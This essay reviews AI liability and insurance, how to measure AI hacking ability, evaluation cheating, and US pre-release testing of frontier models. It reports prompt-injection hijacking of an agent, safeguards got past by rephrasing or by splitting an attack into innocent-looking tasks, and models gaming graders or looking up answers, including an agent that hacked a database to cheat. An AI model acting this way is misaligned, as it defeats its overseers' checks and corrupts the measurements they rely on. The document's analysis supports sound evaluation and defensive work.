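Jack Cable and Aeva Black, who worked on open-source security at CISA, distinguish misuse, where the organization running a model wants the harm, from harms it does not want in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. The hospital wants its agent to work safely, so the developer can build in protections and expect the hospital to leave them on. A criminal will try to remove them. To defend against criminals, Cable and Black would mainly rely on making the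 software that criminals attack secure by design.

If criminals can strip the protections from a published model, strict liability would make its developer liable for harm it could no longer prevent. The threat of liability could still affect whether developers publish models, which may be what some supporters want.

Cable and Black see great value in models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. But they argue that developers who publish the weights without the training data have a responsibility to ensure safe outputs, since outsiders cannot fully inspect such models. They do not propose making this a legal duty. Doing so would depart from the usual treatment of open-source programmers.

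### Is an AI system a product?

Sharkey (2024), a law professor at New York University, argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts can adapt existing law to AI, as they did for cars and mass-produced goods. Her approach covers both attacks and mistakes, but it first has to overcome an old distinction between products and services.

In one case, readers fell severely ill after eating mushrooms they had found using an encyclopedia. The court dismissed their product liability claims against the publisher because it considered the book's ideas expression, not a product. Other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and Sharkey doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's answer resembles a chart or a book.

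She would ask instead whether the system is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. ChatGPT would count as a product, while an agent trained on one law firm's documents might count as a service. Under this test, a vendor that sold the same agent to hundreds of pharmacies would face product liability, but one that built a custom agent for a single hospital might not.

The patient would still have to prove a defect. Most American courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars think this will usually be infeasible because AI decisions are opaque. Many of them therefore favour strict liability, a conclusion he disputes.

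Red-teaming could help with proof. If other models ignored the advertisement when given the same email, the patient would not have to explain why the agent obeyed it. The competition found no clear trade-off between capability and resistance, which would weaken a reply from the vendor that those models were worse at the rest of the job. Comparing models is harder when a mistake involves no attacker, unless someone has measured how often different models overlook urgent messages.

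Sharkey would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most easily. The model's developer could train it to resist hijacking, the vendor could restrict the agent's powers, and the hospital could have a pharmacist check the mailbox. The vendor could probably prevent the harm most easily here, but Sharkey notes that a developer may also be liable for supplying a defective component. She adds that manufacturers have duties after a sale, so testing a model before release would not be enough. A continuing duty suits hijacking because attackers keep finding new methods.

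Hamin wants regulation alongside lawsuits, as in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale and lawsuits later reveal risks that the review missed. She thinks that until AI has a similar regulator, lawsuits could push companies to monitor their products and produce the information needed for future rules.

Her approach would do less for customers who only lose money. The injured patient could sue, but if a hijacked agent made the hospital miss a contract deadline, the economic loss rule could block the hospital's claim in many states.

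### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability would make AI much safer, because companies would insure against it. A careless company's costs would then depend largely on its premium, and cyber insurers have been poor at matching premiums to risk.

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would learn which safeguards worked and reward them with lower premiums, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. The market grew, but insurers mostly did not reward better security. Victims kept many incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that it had forgotten to enable it on old accounts. Most insurers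 set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could pay the same as before.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still because few companies report AI failures, there is little agreement on which safeguards work, and a flaw in one popular model could affect many policyholders at once. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) allows for exceptions such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be common enough to yield good statistics.

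Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham have since responded to such worries in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026). They predict that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their prediction is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI liability is uninsurable, but it doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's main point that cyber insurance became a large business without doing much for security.

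Better evidence against them is that multi-factor authentication became standard after insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s, as Tech Policy Press reports. Insurers can evidently spread a simple safeguard. Checking how well customers use it is another matter, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a cyber insurance market that took about 20 years to mature without developing a way to do so. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

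The risk of hijacking is hard for insurers to price. An insurer could ask which model a customer uses and look up its test results, but those results depend on the test and soon go out of date. CSIS also notes that insurers cannot see which models their customers are running.

The objection is weaker for companies that cannot buy enough insurance. Some AI developers have considered setting aside investors' money for claims, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement itself, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Whatever insurers know about AI, a developer that pays its own damages has a direct reason to prevent further claims, and a much stronger one than a small vendor with full insurance and a flat premium.

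Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies from the start to test and audit their systems and report harm. They praise California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report risks and safeguards. Such reports could supply some of the data that Hamin, Herr and Scott found missing in cybersecurity. But the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The pharmacy's patient would still have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

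## How should government measure what AI can do in hacking?

Whether a vendor took reasonable care depends partly on what attackers can do, and AI is changing that. Hacking consists of many different tasks, so "can AI hack?" is too broad a question to test. In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) divided an attack into phases and asked, for each phase, whether generative AI makes experienced hackers more effective and whether it lets people with little skill do something they could not do before.

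If AI mainly helps experts, governments should worry about hostile states breaking into sensitive systems. If it mainly helps novices, the danger is a surge of fairly simple attacks on businesses and hospitals. The authors doubted that organizations would cope well with such a surge.

### An attack in five phases

The phases come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that MITRE maintains. Hamin and Scott condensed its 14 steps into five and reached these findings in February 2024:

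| Phase | What the attacker does | Help for novices | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Faster searches of public information | Some time saved, but good tools already existed |
| Gaining access | Steals a password or exploits a flaw | Phishing emails and simple exploits for known flaws | Convincing fake audio and video, but little help finding new flaws |
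| Escalation and lateral movement | Gains more privileges and reaches other systems | Slight help with basic commands | Little evidence of any |
| Impact | Steals or encrypts data | Little, since criminals could already buy ransomware | Modest help with writing code |
| Evasion of defences | Hides the activity | Too early to say | Faster custom code |

Most published accounts of hacking with a chatbot came from experts who knew what to ask. The online edition of DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* therefore includes an experiment with beginners, run in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had no coding experience, spent a week on online hacking games, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for some levels and Google Search for others.

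ChatGPT saved time when the participants needed a single command, such as one to find a file. It was less useful on harder problems. In one level, they had to recover text by reversing the steps that encrypted it. ChatGPT gave an answer with 25 of the 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. One participant followed a wrong answer for more than an hour. ChatGPT also refused many direct questions about breaking into websites, but participants often got an answer by rephrasing them.

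With only four participants, the experiment was too small to show how much AI helped novices on average. It is more useful for understanding why they struggled. A beginner who needs the model's help cannot tell when the model is wrong.

### What a test should ask

Hamin and Scott recommended that governments build testing standards around the same divisions. Testers would ask which phases a model can support and how much harm an improvement in each phase would cause. They would compare the model with a skilled hacker using existing tools, and separately with an unskilled one using simple tools. They would also check whether the model could link several phases.

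The comparison with existing tools matters because almost any useful software helps hackers a little. Search engines and vulnerability scanners do, but society has accepted them for their other benefits.

The authors wanted testers to try each model with and without its safeguards. Safeguards are hard to design because a request that helps a hacker can look like an ordinary one. In one study they cite, ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email but agreed to write a marketing email that served the same purpose.

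If models kept improving in the most dangerous areas, the authors thought lawmakers should consider requiring tests before release. They pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which can make medical device manufacturers justify their security testing because it controls access to the market. They also wanted the government to share results with the public and help outside researchers get access to models. An auditor who depends on a developer's permission has a reason to keep quiet about bad results.

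### Why one ability helps both sides

In DFRLab's *AI in Cyber and Software Security* (August 2024), Hamin, Jennifer Lin and Trey Herr examined what makes AI useful or dangerous in security. Some of what makes it useful also makes it dangerous. A model that finds unknown flaws would help the file-transfer company fix its program, but would also help a criminal break in. Open models give small firms and volunteer programmers cheap tools, but users can remove the models' safeguards.

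Trust also brings both a benefit and a risk. The less a person has to check a model's work, the more time the model saves, but the more damage an unnoticed error or a hijacked agent can do. The paper cites a Stanford experiment in which only 3% of the programmers who used an early coding assistant wrote a secure encryption function, compared with 22% of those who worked without it.

The authors favoured disclosure rules and research into labelling AI-generated media because realistic impersonation mostly helps attackers. Better measurement mostly helps defenders, since an operator who knows how accurate a model is and how well it resists attack can decide how much to let it do unsupervised.

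A high score on a hacking test doesn't show by itself whether a model makes the world less secure, because that also depends on whether defenders can use the model before attackers do and how quickly they install the resulting fixes.

### How the findings aged

In early 2024, Hamin and Scott saw no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. GPT-4, the strongest of 27 models in one evaluation, succeeded in 42% of command-line tasks and 29% of web-browsing tasks. Models also did not seem to outperform existing tools at finding vulnerabilities.

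Both findings are now out of date. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to stealing data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to do defensive testing. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

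In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's description in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asks it to. It can also combine several flaws in one attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and OpenAI soon gave a limited group a preview of a model with similar abilities.

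Hamin and Scott's method has held up better than their findings. They warned that three abilities in particular might require urgent action: finding unknown flaws more efficiently than people or existing tools, faking video or biometric data well enough to pass for a real person, and carrying out several phases of an attack autonomously. Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws, and the 2025 campaign came close to full autonomy. Testing novices and experts separately is also still worthwhile. The campaign showed that AI can give a skilled group speed and scale, but it is poor evidence of what a beginner could do, because experienced people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

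Tests of novices do need to change. In 2023, novices failed largely because they could not check ChatGPT's answers. An agent can run its own code, see that it fails and try again, so a test in which a beginner questions a chatbot would now miss much of the help AI can give. Testers should also record how long an attack took, what it cost and how often a person had to step in. An agent that usually fails may still be dangerous if it can try thousands of targets cheaply.

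### When a model cheats on the test

A test score is useful only if a model that passes has the ability being tested. At CAISI, Hamin and Edelman investigated how often models pass without it. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding what the evaluators wanted.

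They distinguish two kinds. In *solution contamination*, a model obtains information that gives away the answer, for instance by finding a published solution online. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the intended task. In one test, models were supposed to affect a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but some overloaded it instead.

CAISI had too many transcripts (records of what a model did during each attempt) for people to read them all, so it used AI reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the process. Each reviewer received the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and, where available, the intended solution, and rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful one. The rates are lower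 bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

| Test | Task | Type of cheating | Rate of successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking competitions | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
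| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit known vulnerabilities | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These could be percentages of all attempts or only of successful ones. They are probably of all attempts, judging by CAISI's counts for SWE-bench Verified. Five models tried 498 tasks once each, and OpenAI's o4-mini successfully gamed the grader five times. That is 0.2% of the 2,490 attempts, but it would be 0.3% of the successes if the models solved two-thirds of the tasks.

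Pooling the results hides how much the models differ. CAISI found no successful grader gaming by the other four models on this test, so o4-mini's rate was five out of 498, or 1%.

Even a low rate can distort a score, because the grader counts each successful cheat as a solved task. With both figures as shares of all attempts:

score without cheating = reported score − cheating rate

Suppose a model scores 30% on CVE-Bench and cheats at the average rate of 4.8%. Without those cases it would score 25.2%, so cheating has raised its score by almost a fifth. If it scored 10%, removing them would leave 5.2%, so cheating would have nearly doubled its score. Cheating can also reverse a ranking, because another model that scored 27% without cheating would appear weaker than the one with 30%, although it exploited more of the vulnerabilities. Subtracting these cases may slightly understate a model's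 ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly.

CAISI's CVE-Bench results cover only 15 tasks. If each task counts equally, a model can gain 6.7 percentage points by exploiting a loophole in one task on every attempt. CAISI found several models using the same loopholes. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model tried to guess an answer at least once, but none succeeded.

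Cheating on tests may become a bigger problem as models improve. CAISI's *Background* to the findings describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The evaluation company Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many tests. An internal OpenAI agent has since hacked Hugging Face's production database to cheat on an evaluation.

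Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, with help from AI tools, close loopholes, and give models clear rules. They also suggest that the designers of each test specify what a model may use, so that different evaluators' results are comparable. During its review, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

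CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency changed its own tests. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets models in hacking tests install software packages and visit approved websites. Real hackers use the internet, so a hacking test that cuts models off from it completely could understate how dangerous they are. The agency also tells models on CVE-Bench that crashing the server without exploiting the vulnerability counts as a failure.

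### Government access before release

Mythos Preview made these measurements more urgent for the White House. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

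Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. CSIS therefore sees the order largely as extending existing practice to more agencies. But the order also gives the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the new arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

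The classified assessment also departs from the advice of Hamin and Scott, who wanted transparency and outside participation. Keeping a test secret prevents a model from looking up the answers, but it doesn't prevent the model from gaming the grader. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public either, and it had the highest cheating rate of the three tests. Without access to transcripts or methods, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has corrected for the same problem.

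The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

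### Is the framework voluntary?

On paper, companies give the government access to their frontier models voluntarily. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress. CSIS calls the order "light-touch" and points out that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access instead of 30.

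The dispute is about what the government did next. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic under export controls to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public until 1 July. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

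Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article, argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. Developers that saw what happened to Anthropic have a strong reason to agree to the next request. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval system opaque and "almost vibes-based". Conner wants Congress to write clear rules, with disclosure and a right to go to court. In 2024, Hamin and Scott had also called for an explicit legal framework to connect test results with the government's power to act on them.

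Conner's evidence shows that the government can delay a release, whatever the order says about licensing. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because both interventions came before the framework was final and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A better test would be what happens to a developer that refuses to take part. Outsiders cannot know whether any developer has refused while the terms and participants remain secret.
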